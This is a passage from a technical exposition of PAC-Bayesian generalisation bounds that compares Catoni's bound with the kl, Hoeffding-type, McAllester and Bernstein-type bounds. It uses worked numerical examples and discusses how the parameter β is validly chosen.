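### The best β and the binary kl

Minimising Catoni's certificate over β gives exactly the number that comes from inverting the binary kl. To see this, take a candidate value p for the true risk. Catoni's inequality at β allows p if

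g(β) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βr ≤ c.

A value p passes at every β if and only if the supremum of g over positive β is at most c. The function g is concave, starts at 0 and has slope p − r there. If p ≤ r, it never rises above 0, so p always passes. If p is larger than r, and r is positive, the maximum is where

pe^(−β) / (1 − p + pe^(−β)) = r,

which rearranges to the odds rule above. At that β, 1 − p + pe^(−β) equals (1 − p)/(1 − r), and so

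**max g = −r ln[p(1 − r)/(r(1 − p))] + ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] = kl(r, p).**

The largest p that passes at every β is therefore the largest p with kl(r, p) ≤ c. It is also the smallest of Catoni's certificates, because p passes at a given β exactly when it is no larger than the certificate there. In the example, kl(0.01, 0.0311) is indeed 0.01. (With no training errors, g keeps rising towards kl(0, p) as β grows, so there is nothing to tune.)

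For fixed p and β, g plotted against the training error r is a straight line with slope −β. This line is tangent to the curve kl(r, p) at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Fixing β in advance means guessing where on the curve the training error will fall. If the guess is good, g is almost as large as kl(r, p), because a tangent stays close to its curve near the point of contact.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove the same identity with the change-of-measure lemma from step 3 of the derivation, applied to two coins instead of two distributions over classifiers. The function f in the lemma then takes only two values, one for a mistake and one for a correct answer, and β is the difference between them. They credit Germain and colleagues with noticing the connection in 2009 and mention other proofs by Catoni and by Foong and colleagues.

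### One bound for every β

Because of the identity, a proof of the kl bound also proves Catoni's bound for all β at once. Allowing β to depend on the sample loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the size of the resulting exponential moment. Maurer works out this moment in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013, usually cited by its original date of 2004).

A fixed classifier with true risk R makes k mistakes with probability C(n,k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. For that sample,

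exp(n kl(k/n, R)) = (k/(nR))^k × ((n − k)/(n(1 − R)))^(n−k).

When we multiply the two and add over k, R cancels:

**E exp(n kl(r(h), R(h))) = Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), for k from 0 to n.**

The same number therefore applies to every classifier whose true risk is strictly between 0 and 1. Each term is the probability that a classifier with true risk exactly k/n makes exactly k mistakes. Replacing every term by 1 would give n + 1, the factor in Langford's version of the kl bound. But most of the terms are far smaller than 1. With Stirling's formula for factorials, Maurer shows that the terms between the two ends are at most about √(n/(2πk(n − k))), and that the whole sum is at most

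e^(1/(12n)) √(πn/2) + 2.

The 2 comes from the terms k = 0 and k = n, which each equal 1. For n ≥ 8, the expression is below 2√n, the simpler factor that most papers use. At n = 1000, the sum is 40.3, Maurer's expression is 41.6 and 2√n is 63.2.

From here the proof follows the steps for Catoni's bound: average over the prior, change to the posterior, then apply the inequalities of Jensen and Markov. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

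**kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.**

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) still starts from this bound. Maurer set out to improve an older version that had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and a denominator of n − 1. Maurer describes the gain as "not spectacular, but significant when viewed in terms of the confidence parameter". With 10,000 examples, a certificate that the older theorem guarantees with failure probability 1/100 has failure probability below 1/10,000 under Maurer's. Maurer also proves that the sum is at least √n, so this method of proof cannot reduce the factor below √n.

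Combining the kl bound with the identity gives the theorem that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues published in 2024. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

**R(Q) ≤ inf over β > 0 of (1 − exp(−βr(Q) − c′)) / (1 − e^(−β)),**

where c′ = (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n. The factor 2 + √(2n) is another simple upper limit on Maurer's sum, and is tighter than 2√n except at small n. The only change from Catoni's theorem is this factor inside the logarithm, which adds 3.8 to KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) at n = 1000. At β = 1 that is worth about four extra mistakes on the training data. In the running comparison, with r = c = 0.01, the certificate rises from 0.0311 to 0.0364.

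With the same factor inside the logarithm, this theorem and the kl bound always give the same upper limit. The kl bound also gives a lower limit on the same event, which here is about 0.001. The explicit form adds a way to search for a good posterior. For a fixed β, the Gibbs posterior minimises the certificate, and for a fixed posterior, the odds rule gives the best β. Alternating between these two steps never raises the certificate, but it may not reach the best pair, because the certificate is not convex in β. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, also conclude that a Gibbs posterior minimises the kl bound, which is hard to see from the bound's original form.

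### Grids of values

An older solution is to list K values of β before seeing the data and give each a failure probability of δ/K. By the union bound, all K inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user may report the smallest certificate. The formula then has ln(K/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which is larger by ln K, or 2.3 for ten values at any sample size. The values can also have unequal weights that add up to 1, in which case the increase is ln(1/w) for a value with weight w.

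The grid should be geometric, with a constant ratio between neighbours, because the effect of a wrong β depends on the factor by which it is wrong. Alquier compares the arithmetic grid λ = 1, 2, …, n with the powers of e between 1 and n. At n = 1000, the arithmetic grid adds ln n = 6.9 to the complexity term, while the geometric grid has only seven points and adds 1.9. Alquier works with a Hoeffding-type bound, whose best λ is usually well below n. For Catoni's bound at low training error, a grid that stops at n is too short, since the best λ in the running comparison is 1,157. Stopping at e^6 = 403 would give a certificate of 0.048.

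A grid of ten β values, starting at 0.05 with each 1.7 times the last, reaches 5.9. Any β in that range is within a factor of about 1.3 of a grid point, and in the example an error of that size raises the certificate by only 2%. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) suggests choosing the ends of the range by bounding the data-dependent quantities in the formula for the best λ, such as the divergence.

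Catoni's own grid, used in Theorem 1.2.8, has no upper end, so the range of β need not be guessed. It consists of λ = α^k for k = 0, 1, 2, … and some α above 1, with weights 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which add up to 1. The penalty at the k-th point is ln[(k + 1)(k + 2)]. With α = 2, the point nearest to n = 1,000 is λ = 1,024, where k = 10 and the penalty is ln 132 = 4.9. The penalty grows very slowly, roughly as 2 ln ln n. At a million examples, it is 6.1 at the point nearest to β = 1, while the penalty of the bound for every β is 7.3. The grid therefore has the smaller penalty at a million examples, though it had the larger one at n = 1,000.

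Catoni also extends the grid to all λ above 1. Every such λ has a grid point between λ/α and λ, and using that point instead multiplies the complexity term by at most α. This yields a closed formula but loosens the bound considerably. With α = 1.1 and λ near 1,200, the total of KL(Q‖P), ln(1/δ) and the term added by the grid goes from 10 to more than 20. Maurer raises a similar objection to bounds that multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant above 1 to shrink the logarithm of n. In most learning problems the divergence grows faster than ln n, so the constant eventually adds more to the bound than the logarithm did.

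The table compares the procedures at n = 1000 for a spread posterior with r = 0.01 and KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) = 10:

| Procedure | Added to KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.0313 |
| Best of ten values from 0.05 to 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.0344 |
| Every β at once | 3.8 | 0.0364 |
| Catoni's grid with α = 2 | 4.9 | 0.0387 |

A fixed β does best here, and a rough guess is enough, since any value between 0.55 and 2.3 beats the bound that holds for every β simultaneously. Someone who expected a training error of 5% and used Catoni's approximation with c = 0.01 would have fixed β at 0.65. With the actual error at 1%, the certificate would be 0.0342. The guess can draw on anything except the n examples in the bound, including an earlier batch of data. A user with no idea what training error to expect is better off with one of the other procedures, since a fixed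 β of 0.1 would have given 0.115. When the divergence runs into the thousands, the penalties for choosing β are all negligible by comparison.

### Recognising an invalid choice

In a published certificate, the logarithm that contains δ shows how much freedom the author had in choosing β:

- With ln(1/δ), β must not depend on the data, unless the certificate is for a single classifier fixed in advance or a point-mass posterior on a countable set.
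- With ln(K/δ), β may be the best of K values listed beforehand.
- With ln(2√n/δ), or one of the sharper factors, β may be anything.

A λ tuned on the data with an uncorrected ln(1/δ) term is therefore a sign that a certificate for a spread posterior is invalid. A λ given to four significant digits, or a formula for λ that contains the observed training error or divergence, is a reason to check for this mistake. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, citing a remark by Banerjee and Montúfar, describe it in two published papers on unbounded losses, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi. Both papers derived a bound for a fixed λ and then optimised λ without a union bound. Hellström and Durisi later repaired their bound by another method.

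Valid examples are also easy to find. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025), which covers dependent data, minimises over a grid of L values and uses log(L/δ). *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (2021) uses ln(2√n/δ) in Catoni's formula, three years before the theorem for every β appeared in that form.

Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, learn rules for assigning patients to treatments. They use the same data to choose both the temperature of the posterior and the β of the certificate from the seven values 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Tuning the temperature needs no correction, because the theorem covers every posterior. For β, they use the version of the bound that holds for every β simultaneously, with Maurer's sharper factor. This is valid,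 but a union bound over the seven values would have given a smaller penalty, 1.9 instead of 3.7 at n = 1000.

The two parameters are easy to confuse because Catoni uses a single λ for both the bound and the Gibbs posterior. Alquier points out that if a classifier is chosen by its training error alone, a badly chosen λ weakens only the guarantee, but with a Gibbs posterior it also makes the predictions worse. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it is unlikely to give the best predictions.

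A reader who suspects an invalid λ can usually repair the certificate without the data, as long as the report states r(Q), KL(Q‖P), n and δ. Solving kl(r(Q), p) = (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n for the p above r(Q) gives a valid certificate regardless of the λ used. In the running comparison, this repair raises the certificate from an invalid 0.0311 to 0.0364.

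## Why Hoeffding-style bounds are looser at low training error

Catoni's bound uses the exact exponential moment of a 0-or-1 error. Many other PAC-Bayesian bounds use Hoeffding's upper limit on that moment, which holds whatever the true risk is. The two approaches give almost the same certificate for a classifier that is wrong half the time, but Hoeffding's limit can make the certificate seven times as large when the classifier makes no mistakes on its training data.

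### The same proof with one change

Let X again be the error of a fixed classifier with true risk R on one example. Its centred log-moment is

ψ(β) = ln E exp(β(R − X)) = βR + ln(1 − R(1 − e^(−β))).

The function Φ_β in Catoni's proof satisfies βΦ_β(R) = βR − ψ(β), so ψ(β) is the amount by which the proof has to discount the true risk. Hoeffding's lemma, which Seldin states for any bounded variable, gives a limit for variables between 0 and 1:

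ψ(β) ≤ β²/8.

The Hoeffding-type bound comes from putting β²/8 in place of ψ(β). The exponent U(h) becomes nβ(R(h) − r(h)) − nβ²/8, and the expectation of e^U is at most 1 where before it was exactly 1. Averaging over the prior, changing to the posterior and applying Markov's inequality all work as before. The new exponent is linear in R(h), so the proof doesn't need Jensen's inequality and has no function to invert at the end. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

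**R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + β/8 + c/β.**

The user must again fix β before seeing the data. The sum β/8 + c/β is smallest at β = √(8c), where its two terms are equal, and the bound is then

**R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(c/2).**

The best β here depends on c alone, whereas in Catoni's bound it also depends on the training error. Alquier points out that with a uniform prior on a finite set, a user who will pick a single classifier knows c in advance and can therefore set β to its best value at no cost. (The formula for λ printed in that example has the logarithm in the denominator by mistake. For M classifiers it should be λ = √(8n ln(M/δ)).)

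Alquier works out a case with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a best training error of 0.26. The Hoeffding-type bound is 0.322, and Catoni's is only slightly tighter at 0.316. If the best training error were zero, the Hoeffding-type bound would be 0.062 and Catoni's would be 0.0076.

### The missing variance

Hoeffding's β²/8 comes from a limit on variance. Both ψ and its slope are zero at β = 0, and its second derivative at β is the variance of a coin with bias

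Re^(−β) / (1 − R + Re^(−β)).

A coin toss with bias q has variance q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. Integrating 1/4 twice with respect to β gives the β²/8 in Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma therefore bounds every classifier's errors as if they had the variance of a fair coin toss.

The errors of a classifier with true risk 0.01 have variance 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth of 1/4. As β grows, the bias in the formula above falls below 0.01 and the variance shrinks further. At β = 1, the exact value of ψ is 0.0037, while β²/8 is 0.125, about 34 times as large. For a classifier with true risk 0.5, the exact value is 0.120. The largest value for any true risk at β = 1 is 0.123, so β²/8 is close to the smallest limit that holds for every true risk. But such a limit doesn't depend on the training error, which carries information about the true risk.

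In the running comparison, with r = c = 0.01, the overestimated variance loosens the Hoeffding-type certificate in two ways. At β = 1 the certificate is 0.145, mostly because of the term β/8. At its best value, β = 0.283, the certificate falls to 0.0807, but the complexity term c/β rises to 0.035. Catoni's formula gives 0.0517 at β = 0.283 and 0.0311 at its own best value, β = 1.16. Of the total gap of about 0.050, about 0.029 therefore comes directly from the inflated variance, and the other 0.021 comes from having to use a smaller β.

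### McAllester's square-root bound

The square-root bound that McAllester published in 1999 has the same weakness. Its modern form follows from the kl bound and Pinsker's inequality, which says that kl(r, p) ≥ 2(p − r)². With Maurer's factor, the result is

**R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).**

This bound is r(Q) + √(c/2) with an extra logarithm, which comes from avoiding the choice of β. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe it as the PAC-Bayesian counterpart of Hoeffding's inequality.

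Pinsker's inequality, like Hoeffding's lemma, replaces a variance with its maximum value, 1/4. The derivative of kl(r, p) with respect to p is (p − r)/(p(1 − p)). Replacing the variance p(1 − p) with 1/4 gives 4(p − r), and integrating from r to p gives 2(p − r)². Maximising β(p − r) − β²/8 over β gives the same expression, so McAllester's bound is related to the Hoeffding-type bound as the kl bound is to Catoni's.

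Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, compares McAllester's theorem with the ordinary union bound. For a finite set of classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound weighted by the prior P bound the risk of each classifier separately. Averaging these bounds over Q gives a square root that contains KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) + ln(1/δ), where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how widely Q spreads its weight. McAllester's theorem replaces H(Q) with a logarithm of n.

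The earlier posterior with equal weight on 50 simple spam filters has divergence ln 4 = 1.39 and entropy ln 50 = 3.91. These add up to ln 200, which is also the divergence of a posterior that puts all its weight on one simple filter, so spreading the weight does not tighten the union bound. At n = 1000, McAllester's theorem is only slightly tighter, since even the sharper factor 2 + √(2n) has a logarithm of 3.8, nearly as large as the entropy. Its main advantage is on continuous sets of classifiers, where the entropy term becomes infinite.

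### When there are no training errors

If r(Q) = 0, Catoni's certificate is (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−β)), which keeps falling as β grows. In the limit it is

**R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−c),**

which is slightly less than c.

The proof becomes very simple as β tends to infinity, because exp(−nβr(h)) then tends to 1 if h makes no mistakes on the sample and to 0 if it makes any. Its expectation therefore tends to (1 − R(h))^n, the probability that h classifies all n examples correctly, and the argument depends only on this probability.

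For a posterior concentrated on one classifier h, the certificate is the true risk at which the probability of no training errors equals δP(h). With n = 1000 and c = 0.01, the certificate is 0.00995, and a filter with this true risk would classify all 1,000 messages correctly in about one in 22,000 samples. Markov's inequality holds with equality here because e^U takes only two values, one of which is zero.

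Setting β to infinity also requires no correction for tuning, because β is still fixed in advance and the ln(1/δ) term stays the same. The choice is risky, though, because a single training error raises the certificate to 1. A user who expects no training errors but isn't sure can fix β = 5 instead. With c = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the certificate is then 0.0100 with no training errors and 0.0150 with one.

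The Hoeffding-type bound gives √(c/2) = 0.0707 in the same situation. Let K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), so that c = K/n, and suppose K stays fixed as n grows. Certifying a risk of 1% with no training errors then takes about 100·K examples with Catoni's bound and 5,000·K with the Hoeffding-type bound. For K = 10, that is 1,000 examples against 50,000. For a risk of 0.1%, the figures are about 1,000·K and 500,000·K.

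*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) uses McAllester's bound to compare two priors over decision trees, with δ = 0.05. For the simplest tree model under one of these priors, ln(1/P(h)) is only 0.37, yet with 300 examples the bound adds 0.107 to the training error. If that model made no training mistakes, the kl bound with the same logarithm would limit its risk to at most 0.023.

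Zero training error matters in practice because, as Alquier notes, deep networks can usually classify their training data perfectly. But r(Q) = 0 requires essentially every classifier in the posterior to have zero training error, and a posterior spread around a perfect network may include imperfect ones. Catoni describes a posterior that avoids this problem, obtained by restricting the prior to the classifiers that label the training sample exactly as the trained one does. If the prior gives that set probability A, the divergence is ln(1/A), which is finite whenever A is positive, even on a continuous set.

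Even with its better exponential moment, Catoni's bound is close to 1 when the divergence K is much larger than the number of training examples. Alquier considers small networks that classify images of 100 × 100 pixels, with 100 hidden units and every weight equal to −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, so under a uniform prior K is about 693,000. If one of them makes no mistakes on 10,000 images, the Hoeffding-type formula gives 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58) and Catoni's gives almost exactly 1. Certifying a risk of 1% would take 69 million images with Catoni's bound and about 3.5 billion with the Hoeffding-type bound.

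### Fast and slow rates

The advantage of Catoni's bound shrinks as the training error rises. With c = 0.01 and each bound at its best β, the certificates are:

| Training error | Best β in Catoni's bound | Catoni's bound | Hoeffding-type bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no upper limit | 0.00995 | 0.0707 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.0311 | 0.0807 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.0869 | 0.1207 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.2603 | 0.2707 |
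| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.5704 | 0.5707 |

The Hoeffding-type bound adds 0.0707 to every training error, and its best β is always 0.283. Catoni's bound adds between 0.010 and 0.070, depending on the training error. At a training error of one half, where the variance really is close to 1/4, the two bounds are nearly equal, and so are their best values of β.

A short expansion explains the pattern. For small β, ψ(β) is about β²R(1 − R)/2, so Catoni's inequality is roughly

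R ≤ r + βR(1 − R)/2 + c/β.

The best β is √(2c/(R(1 − R))), and the last two terms then add up to √(2R(1 − R)c). Replacing the unknown R under the square root by r changes the result only by an amount of order c, which gives

**R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( 2r(Q)(1 − r(Q))c ) + O(c).**

Replacing r(1 − r) with 1/4 turns the square root into √(c/2), the Hoeffding-type penalty. Audibert derives the corresponding expansion of the kl bound with an explicit remainder of 4c/3, where c includes that bound's extra logarithm. At r = 0.2 and c = 0.01, the first two terms give 0.2566, and the actual remainder is 0.0037.

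Since c = K/n, the square-root term shrinks like 1/√n, which learning theorists call the slow rate, and the remainder shrinks like 1/n, the fast rate. With no training errors, the square-root term vanishes and Catoni's bound has the fast rate. Audibert and Alquier point out that the kl bound also reaches the fast rate in this case, while McAllester's bound keeps the slow one. The slow rate at zero training error is therefore a defect of McAllester's bound, not a sign that the learning problem is hard.

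The change from one rate to the other is gradual, and it depends on the number of training mistakes as well as on their rate. With k mistakes, the square-root term is worth about √(2kK) extra mistakes and the remainder is worth somewhere around K. The two are comparable when k is about K/2, or five mistakes for K = 10. With K held at 10, the certificates change with n as follows:

| Examples | Catoni's, no errors | Hoeffding-type, no errors | Catoni's, 1% errors | Hoeffding-type, 1% errors |
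|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.71% | 1.15% | 1.7% |

When the training error r stays at 1%, both bounds eventually approach it at the slow rate. However, the excess of Catoni's bound over r tends to 2√(r(1 − r)) times that of the Hoeffding-type bound, or about one fifth. A user would need about 25 times as many examples to get the same excess from the Hoeffding-type bound. At a training error of 20%, they would need only about 1.6 times as many.

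The Hoeffding-type bound remains popular for other reasons. Alquier begins with it because one short proof covers almost all the variants, and says that the aim at that point is not to give the best bound. It also extends easily to unbounded losses whose fluctuations are no worse than those of a Gaussian variable.

### Two theorems called "Catoni's bound"

Authors use the name "Catoni's bound" for both formulas. Alquier uses it for the Hoeffding-type bound and introduces the 2007 theorem as "another one". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, also call the Hoeffding form a "Catoni bound" and credit it to both the 2007 monograph and Alquier's tutorial. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* instead uses the name for the exact form, which gives the tightest certificates in that paper's setting.

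The formulas themselves are easy to tell apart:

- A separate term λ/(8n), or λC²/(8n) for losses between 0 and C, belongs to the Hoeffding form.
- A denominator 1 − e^(−λ/n) belongs to the 2007 theorem.
- The expression (e^t − 1 − t)/t², with t = λ/n, belongs to a third Catoni bound, a Bernstein-type relaxation that Audibert lists alongside the 2007 theorem.

If a paper gives only the numbers, a reader can rule out the Hoeffding form when the certificate is smaller than r(Q) + √(c/2).

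Ebtekar and colleagues argue that classical generalisation bounds give no reason to prefer one kind of hypothesis to another. For PAC-Bayesian bounds, they observe that applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the divergence unchanged, and with it the limit on the gap between true and empirical risk. This is exactly right for the Hoeffding form, because its limit on the gap doesn't depend on the training error. In the 2007 theorem, the limit at c = 0.01 ranges from 0.010 to 0.070 for training errors up to one half, so the transformation preserves it only if the training error also stays the same. Their wider argument still holds, because neither formula gives a reason to prefer any classifier before the user has chosen a prior and seen the data.

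### The ranking after tuning costs

A fair comparison has to include any penalty for choosing β in each bound. For any given β and c, Catoni's bound is never larger than the Hoeffding-type bound, because ψ(β) never exceeds β²/8. The penalty therefore can't reverse their order as long as both bounds use the same fixed β or the same grid.

The same is true of the two bounds that leave the user nothing to choose in advance, McAllester's and the version of Catoni's that holds for every β at once. Both contain the same extra logarithm, and Pinsker's inequality ensures that McAllester's is never the smaller. The table gives the certificates for n = 1000 and K = 10, with the factor 2 + √(2n) in the last two rows:

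| Bound | Added to K | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-type, β = 0.283 fixed in advance | 0 | 0.0707 | 0.0807 | 0.2707 | 0.5707 |
| Catoni's, β = 0.283 fixed in advance | 0 | 0.0404 | 0.0517 | 0.2614 | 0.5704 |
| McAllester's | 3.8 | 0.0832 | 0.0932 | 0.2832 | 0.5832 |
| Catoni's, every β at once | 3.8 | 0.0137 | 0.0364 | 0.2717 | 0.5826 |

The Hoeffding-type bound can be tighter than Catoni's only when β is chosen differently for each. Suppose the spam filter's owner decides in advance to spread the posterior equally over the best 50 of 1,100 equally weighted filters. The divergence is then ln 22 whatever the data, so the owner knows c beforehand and can use the best β in the Hoeffding-type bound without a penalty. If K were 10, that bound would beat the version of Catoni's that holds for all β simultaneously once the training error passed about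 19%. At a training error of 20%, the Hoeffding-type certificate is 0.2707 and Catoni's is 0.2717. But the owner could also put the same fixed β into Catoni's formula and get 0.2614.

An owner who doesn't know what the training error will be may still prefer a certificate that holds for every β. Compared with fixing β at 0.283, this raises the certificate by 0.010 at a training error of 20% and by 0.012 at 50%, but lowers it by 0.015 at 1% and by 0.027 at 0%.

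## When a Bernstein-type bound is the better choice

A Bernstein-type bound can improve on Catoni's only when the loss can take values other than 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma uses the variance of a fair coin toss for every loss, while Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the loss itself. For zero-one loss, Bernstein's inequality removes most of the slack in a Hoeffding-based bound when training error is low, but Catoni's bound is still tighter.

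### Bernstein's idea

Let X be the loss of a fixed classifier on one example, R its mean and v its variance. The proof needs an upper limit on ψ(β) = ln E exp(β(R − X)). If we expand the exponential in powers of β, the linear term has expectation zero and the quadratic term has expectation β²v/2. R − X is never above 1, so the higher terms shrink at least as fast as a geometric series with ratio β/3. In the form that Seldin proves, the result for β below 3 is

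ψ(β) ≤ β²v / (2(1 − β/3)).

For a classifier with true risk 0.01 and β = 1, this limit is 0.0074, about twice the exact value.

The user doesn't know v. For zero-one loss it equals R(1 − R), which is at most R, so one remedy is to put R in its place and solve for R. Audibert records an earlier Catoni bound of this kind:

R(Q) ≤ (r(Q) + c/β) / (1 − (e^β − 1 − β)/β).

In the running comparison, with r = c = 0.01, the best value of the Bernstein-type bound is 0.0422, compared with 0.0311 for the 2007 theorem. This gap is consistent with Catoni's reason for dropping the Bernstein bound that appeared in earlier drafts.

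### From Catoni's bound to a Bernstein-type bound

A better Bernstein-type bound comes from loosening Catoni's theorem in two steps. The first step leads to the familiar linear version:

**R(Q) ≤ (βr(Q) + c) / (1 − e^(−β)).**

This step replaces the exponential moment of a Bernoulli variable with that of a Poisson variable of the same mean, whose variance is R instead of R(1 − R). When errors are rare, the two variances are almost equal, and the best value in the running comparison rises only from 0.0311 to 0.0315.

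The other step uses 1 − e^(−β) ≥ β − β²/2. For β below 2 it gives

**R(Q) ≤ (r(Q) + c/β) / (1 − β/2).**

Thiemann and colleagues published this formula in 2017. Their c includes the kl bound's extra logarithm, so the formula holds for all β simultaneously. They derived it from the kl bound using the inequality √(xy) ≤ (βx + y/β)/2. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) uses the same inequality to prove a matching lower bound, (1 − β/2)r(Q) − c/β.

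To find the best β, write p for the certificate, so that p = r + βp/2 + c/β. With p held fixed, the right-hand side is smallest at β = √(2c/p), which gives p = r + √(2cp). This is a quadratic equation in √p, and its solution is

**p = r + c + √(c² + 2rc).**

Rivasplata and colleagues published an equivalent formula in 2019. It gives 0.0373 in the running comparison. With no training errors it gives 2c, twice the limit from Catoni's bound, because β can't grow indefinitely here. The denominator reaches zero at β = 2, and the best choice is β = 1.

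Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this loss by starting from the linear version and loosening it differently. Let u = e^β − 1. The inequality ln x ≤ (x − 1/x)/2, applied to x = e^β, turns the linear version into

R(Q) ≤ r(1 + u/2) + c(1 + 1/u),

and the best u, √(2c/r), gives

**R(Q) ≤ r + c + √(2rc).**

They call this a mixed-rate bound because c shrinks at the fast rate and the square-root term shrinks at the slow rate. The bound is symmetric in r and c up to the constant, and it equals c when there are no training errors. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives the same formula in a different way. An older bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin has 2c in place of c.

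The table gives each bound at its best β for c = 0.01, without any penalty for choosing β:

| Bound | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni's | 0.00995 | 0.0311 | 0.2603 |
| Linear version of Catoni's | 0.0100 | 0.0315 | 0.2701 |
| Mixed-rate | 0.0100 | 0.0341 | 0.2732 |
| Bernstein-type (Thiemann, Rivasplata) | 0.0200 | 0.0373 | 0.2740 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin's | 0.0200 | 0.0441 | 0.2832 |
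| Hoeffding-type | 0.0707 | 0.0807 | 0.2707 |

The published forms with no tuning parameters include the extra logarithm. At n = 1000 and r = 0.01, it raises the mixed-rate value to 0.0405 and the Bernstein-type value to 0.0455, while the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all β simultaneously gives 0.0364. The closed forms are easier to interpret and differentiate, but they have no advantage as certificates, since a computer can invert the kl bound in a few steps.

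### Where the Bernstein-type bound loses to Hoeffding's

In the last column of the table, the Bernstein-type bound is worse than the Hoeffding-type bound it was supposed to improve on. The integral behind Pinsker's inequality explains why. For p above r,

kl(r, p) = ∫ (t − r)/(t(1 − t)) dt, for t from r to p,

and the Hoeffding-type bound comes from replacing the variance t(1 − t) with 1/4. Other replacements give the bounds in the chain:

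- Replacing it with t gives p − r − r ln(p/r), and hence the linear version of Catoni's bound.
- Replacing it with p gives (p − r)²/(2p), and hence the Bernstein-type bound.

The risk p is a tighter upper bound on the variance than 1/4 only when p is below 1/4. García-Pérez and colleagues note that the Bernstein-type bound beats the Hoeffding-type one if and only if the risk it certifies is below 1/4. With c = 0.01, the two bounds are equal at a training error of 17.9%. With no training errors, the Bernstein-type bound is 2c and the Hoeffding-type bound is √(c/2), so the Bernstein-type bound is looser once c exceeds 1/8. This matters for large models whose posteriors lie far from the prior. At c = 1/8 both bounds equal 0.25, and Catoni's is 0.118.

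García-Pérez and colleagues partly fix the problem by replacing the variance with p(1 − r), which is valid because t is at most p and 1 − t is at most 1 − r. This multiplies c by 1 − r in the Bernstein-type formula. At r = 0.2 and c = 0.01, the certificate falls from 0.2740 to 0.2651, which is below Hoeffding's 0.2707 but still above Catoni's 0.2603. They also map which of the closed forms is tightest for each pair of r and c. The formula from Pinsker's inequality is tightest over the largest area, and their two bounds are tightest where r and c are both small and where the training error is high.

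### Losses whose variance says something new

Catoni's bound and the kl bound treat a loss X between 0 and 1 as a coin flip with the same mean. The coin flip has the largest variance possible for that mean, because X² ≤ X. If the loss varies much less than the coin flip, a Bernstein-type bound, which depends on the variance, can be tighter.

Take a loss that is 0.25 on half of 1,000 examples and 0.35 on the rest. Its mean is 0.3 and its variance is 0.0025, compared with 0.21 for a coin with the same mean. With c = 0.01, Catoni's certificate is 0.367. (If the user had known beforehand that the loss always stays between 0.25 and 0.35, the best course would have been to stretch that interval to [0, 1] and apply Catoni's bound there. The result, converted back, is 0.307.)

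A Bernstein-type bound can also be the better choice when the loss takes three values. Suppose the spam filter may pass a doubtful message to its owner for a loss of 0.3, while a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If it passes on 90% of the messages and mislabels 2%, its average loss is 0.29 and its variance is 0.017. Catoni's certificate at c = 0.01 is 0.357.

Four families of bounds try to do better in such cases.

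**Empirical Bernstein.** This bound estimates the variance from the sample. As *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) describes the construction, it combines a Bernstein inequality with a separate inequality for the variance through a union bound. Maurer and Pontil's version for a fixed predictor, with sample variance v̂ and average loss r, is

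R ≤ r + √(2v̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The empirical Bernstein bound requires only a bounded loss and has no parameter to set. Its weakness is the last term, which is more than twice ln(1/δ)/n and remains even if the loss never varies. Tolstikhin and Seldin extended the method to PAC-Bayesian bounds in 2013.

**Unexpected Bernstein.** Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, use the average squared loss s in place of the variance. The name refers to the square, which their inequality takes outside its expectation, so that the observed squares enter the bound directly and no separate variance estimate is necessary. For losses of at most 1 it reads

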